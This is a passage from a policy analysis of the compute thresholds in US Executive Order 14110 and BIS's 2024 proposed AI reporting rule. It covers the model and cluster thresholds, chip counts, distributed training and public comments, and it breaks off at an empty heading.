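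The order gives no reason for choosing 10^26. The figure appears to be a round power of ten set above anything then on the market, rather than the result of a calculation about danger. When Biden signed the order, the best-known large model was OpenAI's GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. The threshold was almost five times that estimate.

Heim and Koessler describe three places where a regulator could have put the line in 2024:

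- **Above the frontier, at 10^26 to 10^27.** This covers only models larger than any yet released, whose abilities are hardest to predict. It affects very few companies but could miss a dangerous model that is already in use.
- **At the frontier, at 10^25 to 10^26.** This also covers the most advanced existing models. The EU AI Act took this approach with a line of 10^25.
- **Below the frontier, at 10^24 to 10^25.** This gives a wide safety margin but puts burdens on many developers whose models turn out to be harmless.

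The order took the first approach. State senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 1047, gave the clearest public defence of the same number, 10^26. In a letter quoted by SecurityWeek, he wrote that it excluded many models that, on the evidence so far, "lack the ability to cause critical harm". Testers had already examined the existing public models for highly hazardous capabilities. This explains why a threshold might be set above those models, but it doesn't show that danger begins at 10^26 instead of, say, 5 × 10^25.

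The threshold also kept small developers out of the reporting requirement. Heim and Koessler estimated that the compute for a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, compared with $7 million for 10^25. They assumed that each Nvidia H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, a price they called rather optimistic, and did not include the cost of staff or experiments.

No publicly known model crossed the threshold while the order was in force. The first to cross it in Epoch AI's records was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, the month after Trump revoked the order. The order could still have applied to such models before their release, because it also covered planned and ongoing training.

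### Why biological models got a lower number

The stopgap threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data was 10^23. The order doesn't explain this figure either, but a general threshold would have missed almost all of these models. Heim and Koessler report that specialised biological tools, such as programs that predict protein shapes, generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models. A relatively small model might still help someone design a dangerous protein or virus.

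The lower threshold covers a different group of developers. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* describes 10^23 as roughly the scale of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of that size would cost about $70,000, which many university laboratories and small biotechnology companies could afford. By July 2024 researchers had estimated that one biological model met the threshold, so the immediate burden was small. But chips were getting cheaper, so more developers would have crossed it.

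Heim and Koessler's main doubt was whether compute is the right measure for biology at all. Researchers have good evidence that more compute makes general-purpose models more capable, but much less evidence that it does so for specialised biological tools, where data quality matters more. A small model trained on carefully chosen data about dangerous viruses could be riskier than a much larger one trained on harmless proteins. Heim and Koessler thought a compute threshold might make more sense for large language models that focus on biology, but evidence for those was also scarce.

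The lower threshold applied to models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", but the order did not define "primarily". If it meant more than half of the training tokens, a developer could avoid the lower threshold by adding enough ordinary text, even though the model would still learn from all the biological sequences. A threshold based on the amount of biological data, or on particular kinds of data, would be harder to avoid this way.

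### How well compute predicts capability and risk

The case for using compute as the measure depends on three connections. More compute reduces a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Lower loss usually goes with greater capability, and greater capability usually increases the harm a model could do.

The evidence is strongest for the connection between compute and loss, where researchers have repeatedly found regular relationships called scaling laws. The connection between loss and capability is less regular. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Risk is the hardest to predict because it also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler support compute thresholds but still call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

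Epoch AI has tested how closely training compute tracks capability. For a set of models with known training compute, it hid each model's figure in turn and estimated it from the model's scores on standard tests. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, one of the worst cases, the estimate was 4.6 × 10^24 operations when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. The estimates are accurate enough to tell a small model from one a hundred times larger, but not to decide which side of a threshold a model falls on when it is close to it. Epoch AI left out reasoning models because their scores may relate to compute differently.

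Reasoning models have since weakened the connection between training compute and capability. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding. It roughly estimated that the new training techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute by about ten times and keep the same performance. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models like GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

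Heim and Koessler had partly allowed for this in 2024. They expected better post-training to improve models, and suggested that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower to leave room for it. That margin would have roughly covered the gain Epoch AI later estimated. The order had no such margin because its threshold was already above the frontier.

Compute used after training is a bigger problem for the threshold. A user can have a finished model think for longer, or have it try a problem many times and keep the best answer. This inference-time compute can make the model more capable without adding to its training total. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that neither the American order nor the EU AI Act addressed it. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that makes heavy use of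 inference. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but it is well established that using more compute at inference can reduce the training compute a capability requires.

A drafter can't simply add inference to the compute count, because a developer doesn't know before training how much compute future users will use. It would be more practical to keep the threshold for deciding who reports and require those developers to test their models with large amounts of inference compute. This would improve the information about models above the threshold but wouldn't address capable models below it.

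Bommasani and colleagues concluded that regulators should not use training compute alone and that, if they use it at all, it may work best as a first filter. Regulators could use it to identify, with little effort, developers who might need closer scrutiny, then use better evidence to decide what those developers had to do. People who commented on a draft of the California report all accepted that training compute had significant flaws as a measure, but some called compute thresholds necessary and others wanted the report to reject them more firmly.

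The first-filter argument is persuasive for a reporting duty, where including a low-risk model only means some paperwork for the company. It is much weaker for a rule that would stop a company from releasing a model. Section 4.2 required only reports, so the argument applies well to it. But the section did less about risky models that fall below the threshold. Under the EU AI Act, a developer above the 10^25 threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and regulators can designate a model below it based on other evidence, such as its capabilities and number of business users. The order's stopgap conditions did not allow either kind of exception.

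### How many models are above 10^26

Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 contains 33 models that it estimated at 10^25 operations or more. It put only two above 10^26. It estimated Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 with high confidence. Its estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was speculative, with a plausible range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so that model may not have exceeded 10^26. Grok 4 followed in July 2025 at about 5 × 10^26, and Epoch AI still described it in 2026 as the largest known training run.

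So two models clearly passed the threshold, and one probably did. The real number in December 2026 is almost certainly much higher, because developers often don't publish the figures needed for an estimate and the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 24 by the end of 2026, with a range of 12 to 38. Some older models are also hard to classify. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 was 6.4 × 10^25, which is below the threshold, but the average error for its method would be enough to put the model above it.

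## Defining a reportable computing cluster

The model threshold depends on a training run, while the cluster threshold covers anyone who owns enough hardware for one, whatever they currently use it for. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on the role of cloud companies in AI regulation, predicted that the cluster reports would help officials identify the companies relevant to frontier AI oversight. But it noted that the threshold of 10^20 operations per second was high enough to miss some clusters that could train a frontier model.

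### What each part of the definition covers

A cluster was reportable only if it met every part of the definition in section 4.2(b) of Executive Order 14110. The machines had to be "physically co-located in a single datacenter", so a cloud company with 200,000 chips spread thinly over 20 cities had nothing to report. But the order did not define a data centre, and large AI sites are often campuses of several buildings. Epoch AI treats buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and are near each other, usually within 10 km. If Commerce had counted each building separately, a company could have put 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in each of four neighbouring buildings without having a reportable cluster.

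The machines also had to be "transitively connected" by links of over 100 gigabits per second. The word "transitively" covers machines connected through switches, as most in a cluster are. Without it, an owner could claim that few of the machines were connected to each other. The speed requirement separates clusters built for joint training from machines that are only housed in the same building. Chips training a model together constantly exchange the adjustments they have calculated, and slow links delay the training. If the only link between two groups of machines ran at 100 gigabits per second or less, the groups were separate clusters.

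The order left unclear whether the threshold of over 100 gigabits per second applies to each cable, each chip or each machine. For example, a machine with eight chips and a 100-gigabit port for each chip has a total of 800 gigabits per second, but no single link exceeds 100.

In its 2024 proposal in the Federal Register, BIS excluded gains from sparsity when calculating a cluster's theoretical maximum speed. Sparsity is a feature that lets some chips skip part of the arithmetic when a fixed share of a model's parameters are zero. Manufacturers often advertise speeds that assume it, which doubles the figure for the H100. BIS also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third counts as two operations, since counting this as one would halve the calculated speed.

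The words "for training AI" most naturally describe the speed, not the owner's current use. A bitcoin-mining hall falls outside the definition because its chips can't train a model, even though they perform an enormous number of integer operations. A cluster that only answers users' questions is covered if the same chips could be used for training. If the words referred to current use, as an owner might argue, owners could avoid reporting until the day they switched a cluster to training.

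### How many chips reach 10^20

Dividing 10^20 by a chip's peak speed gives the number of chips needed to reach the threshold. Figures in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) work out to about 0.99 × 10^15 operations per second for an H100 using 16-bit numbers, and twice that using 8-bit numbers.

The H100 is no longer the typical new chip. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that Nvidia's B300 brought in most of the company's AI revenue and that the H100's share had fallen below 10 per cent. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* equates 39,500 B300s with 100,000 H100s, which makes a B300 about two and a half times as fast as an H100.

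| Chip | Peak speed at 16 bits (operations per second) | Chips needed at 16 bits | Chips needed at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.99 × 10^15 | 101,000 | 50,500 |
| GB200 | 2.25 × 10^15 | 44,000 | 22,000 |
| B300 | 2.5 × 10^15 | 40,000 | 20,000 |

The order did not specify a number format, so an owner of 70,000 H100s could not tell whether to report them. Developers mostly trained models in 16-bit formats when Biden signed the order. But five months later, Clark (2024) wrote in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that several frontier developers, including Inflection, had trained models using 8-bit numbers.

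The 8-bit reading fits the text better, because a "theoretical maximum" for training should be the highest speed at which the chips can train. But under that reading, the threshold covers smaller clusters each time developers learn to train with shorter numbers. Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B300, also have a 4-bit format, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, points out that their advantage over older chips depends on the format used for comparison. BIS's proposal did not settle which format to use for the threshold.

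Under the 16-bit reading, a cluster of 50,000 H100s would be at only half the threshold. With each chip rounded to 10^15 operations per second and 40 per cent utilisation, it could still train a model that reaches the model threshold in about two months:

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^19 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^19) = 5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 58 days

A cluster below the threshold could also train a reportable model, but it would take longer. Rahman calculates that, at recent rates of progress, it makes little sense to train for more than about four and a half months, because a developer that started later with better hardware, better methods and more money would overtake the first one. About 21,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in that time. At 16-bit precision, the cluster threshold was therefore about five times too high to include every cluster that could practically train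 a reportable model.

This gap mattered little for American developers, because they had to report the model anyway. It mattered more for foreign customers of American cloud companies, because the interim test in section 4.2(c) required both the model and the cluster to meet their thresholds. Under the 16-bit reading, a foreign company could have rented 50,000 H100s and trained a model above 10^26 operations without meeting the test.

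BIS already had a solution to the precision problem in its export controls. These use "total processing performance" (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length of the numbers in bits. For the H100, both formats give the same result:

16-bit: 990 × 16 = 15,840

8-bit: 1,980 × 8 = 15,840

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the AI Diffusion Rule gave many countries a quota of 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which a government agreement could double. The basic quota is almost exactly 10^20 operations per second at 8 bits, and the doubled quota is almost exactly 10^20 at 16 bits. If Commerce had set the cluster threshold at 1.6 billion TPP, a cluster would have needed about 101,000 H100s to reach it in either format. TPP's adjustment for number length is exact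 only for chips that double their speed when the number length halves, but a TPP threshold would have removed most of the uncertainty.

### The change from 100 to 300 gigabits per second

BIS's proposal raised the network speed threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre. BIS gave no reason for either change. CCIA (2024), a trade association for internet and technology companies, and SIIA (2024), a trade association for the software and information industry, asked BIS for a consistent way to measure compute, but neither discussed the network speed threshold.

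The most likely explanation for the new figure is that network equipment comes in standard speeds. A limit of 300 gigabits per second falls between the 200-gigabit and 400-gigabit generations, so it excludes older networks but covers the speeds of 400 and above that Rahman calls standard in modern data centres. The change probably did not exclude any large training cluster that existed at the time, because 200-gigabit links were typical of clusters built from Nvidia's older A100 chips, and it would take about 320,000 A100s to reach 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits. However, the higher limit made reporting easier to avoid, because an owner could connect new chips with 200-gigabit links and accept slower training.

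Dropping the single-data-centre requirement had a larger potential effect, because network links alone then determined which machines formed a cluster. The proposed regulatory text required "data center networking", which suggests links inside one site, but BIS used only "networking" when it requested comments on the same threshold. Fibre between distant sites can carry far more than 300 gigabits per second, so under the looser wording a company might have had to count data centres in different states as one cluster.

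### Training one model at several sites

Companies already connect sites to train models. Neowin's *These are the biggest AI data centers owned by Big Tech* reports that Microsoft has linked its Atlanta site to one in Wisconsin, partly to train models for OpenAI. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* says the industry is focusing more on training across buildings and campuses, and cites Google's groups of sites around Omaha and Columbus.

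Under the order, each data centre counted separately. This would make no difference to Microsoft's two sites, since each is large enough to be reportable on its own. But a company with 60,000 H100s in each of two linked data centres would have had no reportable cluster at 16-bit precision, even though it could use all 120,000 chips to train one model. BIS's proposal would have covered the pair if the link between them counted as data centre networking.

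Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, studied a more extreme case, asking whether a well-funded developer could secretly train a large model on many small sites. Each site had to stay below the computing power of 16 H100s, the registration threshold in an international agreement that Aaron Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025. The sites had ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits per second, thousands of times slower than data centre links, and training could last up to two years.

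Such training is possible because each site, or small group of sites, can train its own copy of the model for a while before the copies are combined, so the sites exchange much less data than chips in a normal cluster. Rahman built a simulator that uses published experiments to estimate how much efficiency the developer would lose this way. The estimated hardware costs were:

- **$1.6 million for 10^24 operations**, the limit on training in the proposed agreement;
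- **$31 million for 10^25**, the EU AI Act's threshold, at about three times the cost of training in one place;
- **$3.8 billion for 10^26**, the threshold in the American order and in California's SB 53.

The most expensive run would also produce a worse model than is usual for that much compute. Each small site has little memory, so the developer would have to train a model too small for the compute used. Rahman estimates that the model would only be as good as one trained normally with about 2 × 10^25 operations.

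The result for 10^24 operations is fairly convincing because developers have already come close to that scale. The largest run of this kind that Rahman cites used 4.8 × 10^23 operations. The result for 10^26 is much less certain because a run of that size would be about 200 times larger. The main efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and Rahman extends them to up to 250 times that number. The simulation also assumes that the developer has enough training data, which may not be true at the largest scale.

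These findings matter more for the proposed agreement than for the order, whose cluster threshold was about 6,300 times higher. Rahman's $3.8 billion scenario uses about 75,000 H100s in total. At 16-bit precision, their combined performance would fall below the order's threshold even if they were all in one building. The developer would therefore have had no reason to spread them out, but it would still have had to report the model.

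Rahman recommends that Scher and colleagues add a memory limit to their threshold, so that a site would have to register if it exceeded either the computing speed or the memory of 16 H100s. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, which lets a small site hold a larger model. Rahman estimates that the limit would raise the cost of a secret 10^25 FLOP training run by about half. The limit would make evasion harder but not impossible, so Rahman would combine it with chip tracking, inspections and rewards for whistleblowers.

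### Other cluster thresholds

In December 2024, five senators copied most of the order's cluster definition into a bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024). The bill kept the threshold of 10^20 operations per second and the requirement that machines be co-located. But it covered such machines "including those connected" at over 100 gigabits per second, which makes the network speed an example instead of a requirement, so co-located machines with slower connections could also qualify.

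Biden's Executive Order 14141 of January 2025, on AI infrastructure, defined a "frontier AI data center" as one that could be used, within a reasonable time, to develop a model that roughly matches the state of the art, according to Winston & Strawn's *Biden's Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in AI Infrastructure*. This definition has no numerical threshold, so it doesn't go out of date as chips improve. But an owner can't apply it without knowing what competitors have built and deciding what counts as a reasonable time, which is a serious weakness in a reporting rule with penalties.

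Trump's July 2025 order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (White House, 2025), covers data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100s, so 100 megawatts would be close to the 10^20 threshold at 16 bits. Outsiders can estimate power more easily than computing speed, but the amount of computing per megawatt varies. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 114,000 H100-equivalents per 100 megawatts at Meta's Los Lunas site, which uses B300s, and about 79,000 at Amazon's New Carlisle site.

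A draft export rule reported in 2026 set limits by the number of chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, a buyer of more than 1,000 GB300s, which use the same processor as the B300, would have needed authorisation before getting an export licence. A buyer of 200,000 or more would essentially have had to invest in American data centres. Counting chips is easy, but officials have to revise the limits for each new chip. The limits also applied to purchases, and a buyer might divide one purchase among several clusters.

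| Threshold | What it measures | Approximate size in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 (2023) | Speed, network and a single data centre | 101,000 at 16 bits, 50,500 at 8 bits |
| BIS proposal (2024) | Speed and a faster network | The same |
| Senate bill (2024) | Speed and co-location | The same |
| Order 14141 (2025) | Ability to train a state-of-the-art model | No fixed size |
| Permitting order (2025) | New electrical load for AI | About 100,000, depending on the chips |
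| Draft export rule (2026) | Number of chips bought | 2,500 for authorisation, 500,000 for investment |
| Proposed international agreement (2025) | Speed | 16 |

The treaty threshold is so much lower because Scher and colleagues want to prevent large training runs, including secret ones, and so need to know about almost every group of AI chips. Commerce wanted to know who owned the largest clusters, and a threshold of 16 H100s would have required reports from many universities and small companies.

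### Clusters above the threshold in 2026

In its September 2024 proposal, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its model or cluster thresholds. The world's largest AI data centre that month was Colossus 1 in Memphis, which Epoch AI estimates at about 100,000 H100-equivalents. At 16-bit precision, that is almost exactly 10^20 operations per second, so even this site might not have been reportable.

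The record has since doubled about every seven months. By late November 2026, the five largest sites in Epoch AI's data were all in the United States, and all were far above the threshold under either reading.

| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | Multiple of 10^20 at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 14.6 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 10.1 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | 8.1 |
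| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 7.6 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 7.6 |

A separate count gives a similar figure for Colossus 2. State of AI's *Compute Index* cites Elon Musk's statement in September that the site had 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s. Together, these chips could perform about 1.35 × 10^21 operations per second, or 13.5 times the threshold.

The choice of number format affects whether some smaller sites exceed the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that 19 American sites were above it at 16 bits at the end of May 2026. Another ten would pass it at 8 bits, assuming their chips run twice as fast in that format. At least three more sites, Meta's Los Lunas and Aiken and Anthropic's Lake Mariner, crossed the 16-bit threshold in October and early November. Before its latest expansion, Los Lunas had 39,500 B300 chips, which put it about 1 per cent below the 16-bit threshold.

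Epoch AI groups nearby buildings into one site whether or not a network connects them, so there could be fewer reportable clusters than sites. An owner that ran each building separately might have several clusters below the threshold instead of one above it. Amazon would have to report New Carlisle because it owns the site, even though Anthropic uses it. Alibaba's Zhangbei site in China, at about 130,000 H100-equivalents, is large enough, but BIS's proposal applied only to US persons.

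## Writing the proposed reporting rule and taking comments

BIS published a proposed rule containing the model and cluster thresholds in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024. It took comments for 30 days but never issued a final rule. The proposal is still the department's most detailed published plan for collecting regular reports from AI developers.

### Who had to report, and when

The duty applied to any "covered U.S. person", which meant US citizens and permanent residents wherever they lived, any individual located in the United States, and any organisation formed under American law, including its foreign branches. BIS wrote that its definition of a company could include universities and research centres. An American company that ran its own data centre in Norway would have had to report it. A subsidiary formed under Norwegian law would apparently have had no duty of its own, which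 may have left companies an easy way to avoid reporting foreign clusters.

A covered person had to notify BIS when doing either of two things, or planning to do them within six months:

- conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster above 10^20 operations per second, with links faster than 300 gigabits per second (the order had set 100).

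A company first had to email BIS a notice, due each year on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. A notice due on 15 April had to list everything planned up to 15 October. BIS would then send detailed questions. The company had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to resubmit anything BIS found incomplete, and 7 days to answer requests for clarification, though it could ask for more time to clarify. A company with nothing further to report had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop writing to BIS.

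The six-month look-ahead would not have given BIS timely notice of every run. A developer that decided on 20 April to start a three-month training run on 1 May would not have had to tell BIS about it until 15 July, and BIS might not have received any details until mid-August, after the run had ended.

The draft rule listed the topics that BIS's questions had to cover, but not the questions themselves. The topics were training activities and their security, the ownership and protection of model weights, red-team results, and other matters of safety or national security. BIS could therefore change its questions without amending the regulation, but companies could not tell in advance how much work answering them would take.

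These subjects did not include computing clusters, even though the order required owners to report each cluster's location and total computing power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) asked BIS to add a fifth, on the location, capabilities, use and security of clusters. BIS could have asked about clusters anyway, because its list was not exhaustive, but an owner that trained no models would have had little idea what to prepare.

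The draft also defined "training or training run" as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and gave pre-training and fine-tuning as examples. But it did not specify whether to add together the computation used for each. A company could therefore have counted its pre-training and its reinforcement learning as two runs, each below the threshold, even if their total exceeded it.

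### What BIS expected it to cost

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, and described them as "well-resourced technology companies". It estimated that complying would take them 5,000 hours a year in total, but gave no dollar figure. That would be 1,000 hours each for five companies, or 333 hours each for 15, which is about two months of one employee's time.

Industry groups thought this estimate was far too low. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) says that BIS "vastly underestimates" the time involved. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) surveyed its members and reached a similar view. It said a single report would need staff who run the data centres, build and test the models, forecast customers' demand and give legal advice. Neither group gave its own estimate.

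The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, considered the costs minimal compared with those of developing large models or running large clusters in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024). Rough arithmetic supports this. If reporting had taken ten times as long as BIS estimated, or 3,330 hours per company, and an hour of staff time had cost $200, each company would have spent about $670,000 a year. Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing for one training run at the threshold would cost $70 million, about 100 times as much. The industry's better objection is that much of the work would fall on a few technical experts whose time is hard to replace.

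### The steps from draft to binding rule

| Step | What it adds | How far the reporting rule got |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting and consultation | Definitions, duties and dates in place of a general instruction | BIS wrote the draft after its January 2024 survey |
| White House review | A chance for other agencies to change or stop the draft before publication | Finished before September 2024 |
| Federal Register notice | The exact text, the reasons for it and the legal authority | 11 September 2024 |
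| Comment period | Facts and objections from outside government | Closed on 11 October 2024 |
| Paperwork Reduction Act clearance | The ability to penalise people who do not respond | BIS planned to use an approval it already had |
| Answers to comments | Public reasons for accepting or rejecting each main objection | The rule stopped here: BIS published no answers |
| Final rule | A legal duty to report | Never issued |
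| Entry in the Code of Federal Regulations | A permanent place in the published rules | Section 702.7 never added |

During drafting, the Secretary was supposed to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence about the technical conditions. The published notice does not describe those talks. Other agencies also take part in the White House review, and a draft can fail there without the public ever reading it. This happened to the AI export rule that BIS withdrew in March 2026. The public saw only an entry in the government's regular list of planned rules. According to the entry, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News, the rule would rescind parts of the AI Diffusion Rule and replace them with "a more streamlined framework".

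Most federal rules follow the notice-and-comment procedure in section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act. The Defense Production Act has a similar procedure in section 709, which requires an agency to publish its regulation, allow at least 30 days for comments, consider them all and print written responses with the final version. BIS allowed the minimum 30 days. Executive Order 12866, which governs the White House review, recommends at least 60 in most cases.

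Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the government can't penalise anyone for ignoring a request for information unless the request displays a valid control number from the White House budget office. BIS already had a control number for its industrial surveys in general, and it judged that the 5,000 hours of work the proposed rule would add did not require any change to that approval.

BIS had 101 days between the end of the comment period and the revocation of the order. To finish the rule in that time, it would have had to answer the comments and take the final version through a second White House review. Three and a half weeks in, voters elected a president who had campaigned on repealing the order.

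### How often to report

The trade associations mainly asked for fewer reports. CCIA wanted notices once or twice a year, with 60 days instead of 30 to answer follow-up questions. SIIA (2024), the software industry's association, also asked for one or two a year, and the Chamber of Commerce wanted only one. All three asked what a company had to do about a cluster it had already reported. BIS had said in the introduction to the proposal that a company with no changes could send "a simple notification to that effect", but had left this out of the regulation itself.

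Several nonprofits accepted quarterly notices but thought important events could happen between them. MIRI suggested requiring a company that unexpectedly decided to train a model above the threshold to tell BIS promptly, for example within one business week. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, proposed a one-week deadline for reporting dangerous capabilities the developer had not expected.

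Encode Justice, a youth organisation, proposed in its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that BIS be able to ask questions outside the normal schedule, in the two weeks before or after a large training run and the two weeks before a release. It cited press reports that a leading developer had given its safety team only nine days to test a model, then judged the model unsafe after releasing it. BIS might not have heard about such a case for two and a half months.

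Annual notices would have made the six-month look-ahead much less useful, because a company could have planned, started and finished a training run in the half of the year that no notice covered in advance. Twice-yearly notices would have closed that gap for runs planned well ahead, but not for sudden decisions. The quarterly email was the part of the process that took little work, so BIS could have met much of the industry's complaint by keeping the emails and sending the long questionnaires less often. A short requirement to report unplanned large runs would then have dealt with the nonprofits' concern with little extra work.

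### Confidentiality and sharing

Nobody disputed that the reports would be sensitive. CCIA, SIIA and the Chamber asked BIS to protect them from requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public demand government records. BIS could easily have agreed, because the Defense Production Act already restricts disclosure and the Freedom of Information Act exempts records that another statute protects. An explicit promise would mostly have confirmed existing protections.

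SIIA raised a more practical problem with email. It objected to sending an encrypted attachment and then its password in a separate email, because anyone who broke into the inbox would have both. The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, suggested in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) that BIS publish an encryption key so that only its authorised staff could read the messages. The Center for AI Policy preferred an encrypted file-sharing platform. The industry and the safety groups wanted nearly the same thing on this issue, and BIS had little reason to refuse.

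Commenters disagreed about how much BIS should collect and who else should see it. CCIA and SIIA wanted BIS to collect as little as possible. MIRI proposed three levels of secrecy. The highest would protect training secrets and the location of model weights, and the middle level would let BIS share test results with trusted bodies such as the AI Safety Institute. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* went further and suggested that BIS might become a clearing house that sorted safety information and passed it to whoever needed it. IAPS and Chaudhry also wanted a way for company employees to report to BIS directly.

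Some sharing of the red-team results seems unavoidable. BIS knows how to run industrial surveys, but the government's specialists in testing AI models were at the AI Safety Institute, and without them BIS might not have been able to judge the results.

### What the red-team reports should contain

METR found two drafting problems in the clause on red-team results. The order named four hazards to report on, including help with biological weapons and a model's ability to replicate itself. BIS repeated them in its explanation but left them out of the regulation. The clause also referred to measures that "improve performance on these red-team tests". If a test measures how well a model helps someone build a weapon, higher performance means a more dangerous model. METR suggested replacing "performance" with "safety", restoring the four hazards and tying the clause to NIST's draft guidance.

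METR also listed tests that BIS could ask about. These included Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, and any experiment that measured how much a model helps people plan a biological attack by comparing a group that used the model with a group that didn't.

Chaudhry asked for raw data, including any outliers that companies had discarded, and anonymous profiles of the testers. Companies usually report averages, and an average can hide the one answer in a thousand that would help an attacker. The profiles would show whether a biologist or an amateur had done the testing, and whether the tester had a financial interest in the result. The problem with averages is a good reason to ask about the spread of results, but BIS would have needed many more experts to use raw data from every test. SIIA warned that an "overwhelming volume of data" could make the reports less useful.

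SIIA's comment also suggests that BIS asked about pauses in development or deployment, outside evaluators, and benchmarks in its unpublished January survey. SIIA recommended putting less emphasis on a "pause" and more on whether a company had adopted the right safeguards. It added that outside evaluators are usually in no position to decide whether a model is fit for release, and that the survey's benchmarks would go out of date.

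### Open-weight developers and universities

Mozilla (2024), the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, asked what the rule would mean for an American programmer who contributes in their free time to a large open-source AI project and might not know who started it or what its plans were. Mozilla wanted BIS to work with groups like the Open Source Initiative on guidance for such cases, and to define when an activity counts as "planned". The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology think tank, objected that questions about who owns and possesses the weights make little sense for a model that many people build together. It asked BIS to adjust reporting for open-source models.

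The programmer probably had little to fear, because the duty applied to a person "conducting" a training run, and a run of this size required tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing. The objection about weights is stronger, because once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, questions about who possesses the weights and how they are protected have no useful answer. BIS could have fixed this by asking those questions only about the period before release.

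Universities met the definition of a company but were far below the thresholds. Mozilla mentioned in passing that research institutions often lack the resources to analyse BIS proposals. The lower threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models was the greater risk to them, because some university laboratories could afford to reach it. BIS left those models out of the draft and planned to cover them in a separate survey. This postponed the issue and made it easier for BIS to certify, as the Regulatory Flexibility Act required, that the rule would not significantly affect a substantial number of small organisations.

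Encode Justice pressed BIS to define "primarily" in the biological threshold. It compared a model whose training data was 60 per cent biological with another trained on twice as much data, 40 per cent of it biological. The second model would train on a third more biological data, yet only the first would be subject to the lower threshold. Encode Justice suggested defining the term by either a stated percentage or a fixed quantity of biological data.

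### Which threshold, and whether to raise or lower it

The Center for Data Innovation was the clearest opponent of compute thresholds. It wanted BIS to use a model's performance instead, because a model trained with less compute can be more dangerous than a larger one. But BIS also wanted to know about planned training runs, which a performance test cannot identify. The Center for AI Policy accepted compute as an interim measure. CCIA and SIIA did not contest the use of compute either, but asked BIS to adopt the counting method of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. That would have made reports easier to compare, but it would also have let the companies that had to report decide how to count.

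MIRI, Mozilla and Encode Justice all asked BIS to update the thresholds regularly, with Mozilla and Encode Justice proposing every six months. MIRI expected BIS to lower the compute threshold, because the compute needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, by September 2026 a developer could match a 10^26-operation model from two years earlier with about 1.25 × 10^25 operations. Mozilla, by contrast, wanted the rule to stay focused on the most advanced models instead of covering more and more developers, which would mean raising the threshold as training runs grow.

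BIS leaned toward Mozilla's view, writing that updates might limit how many more companies the rule would affect. The right direction depends on the purpose of the reports. If the department wants to know who is building the most advanced models, it should raise the threshold as the field advances. If it wants to know who can build a model with a particular dangerous ability, it should lower the threshold as that ability takes less computing power to achieve. BIS gave both purposes in its proposal and did not choose between them.

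### Objections to the whole rule

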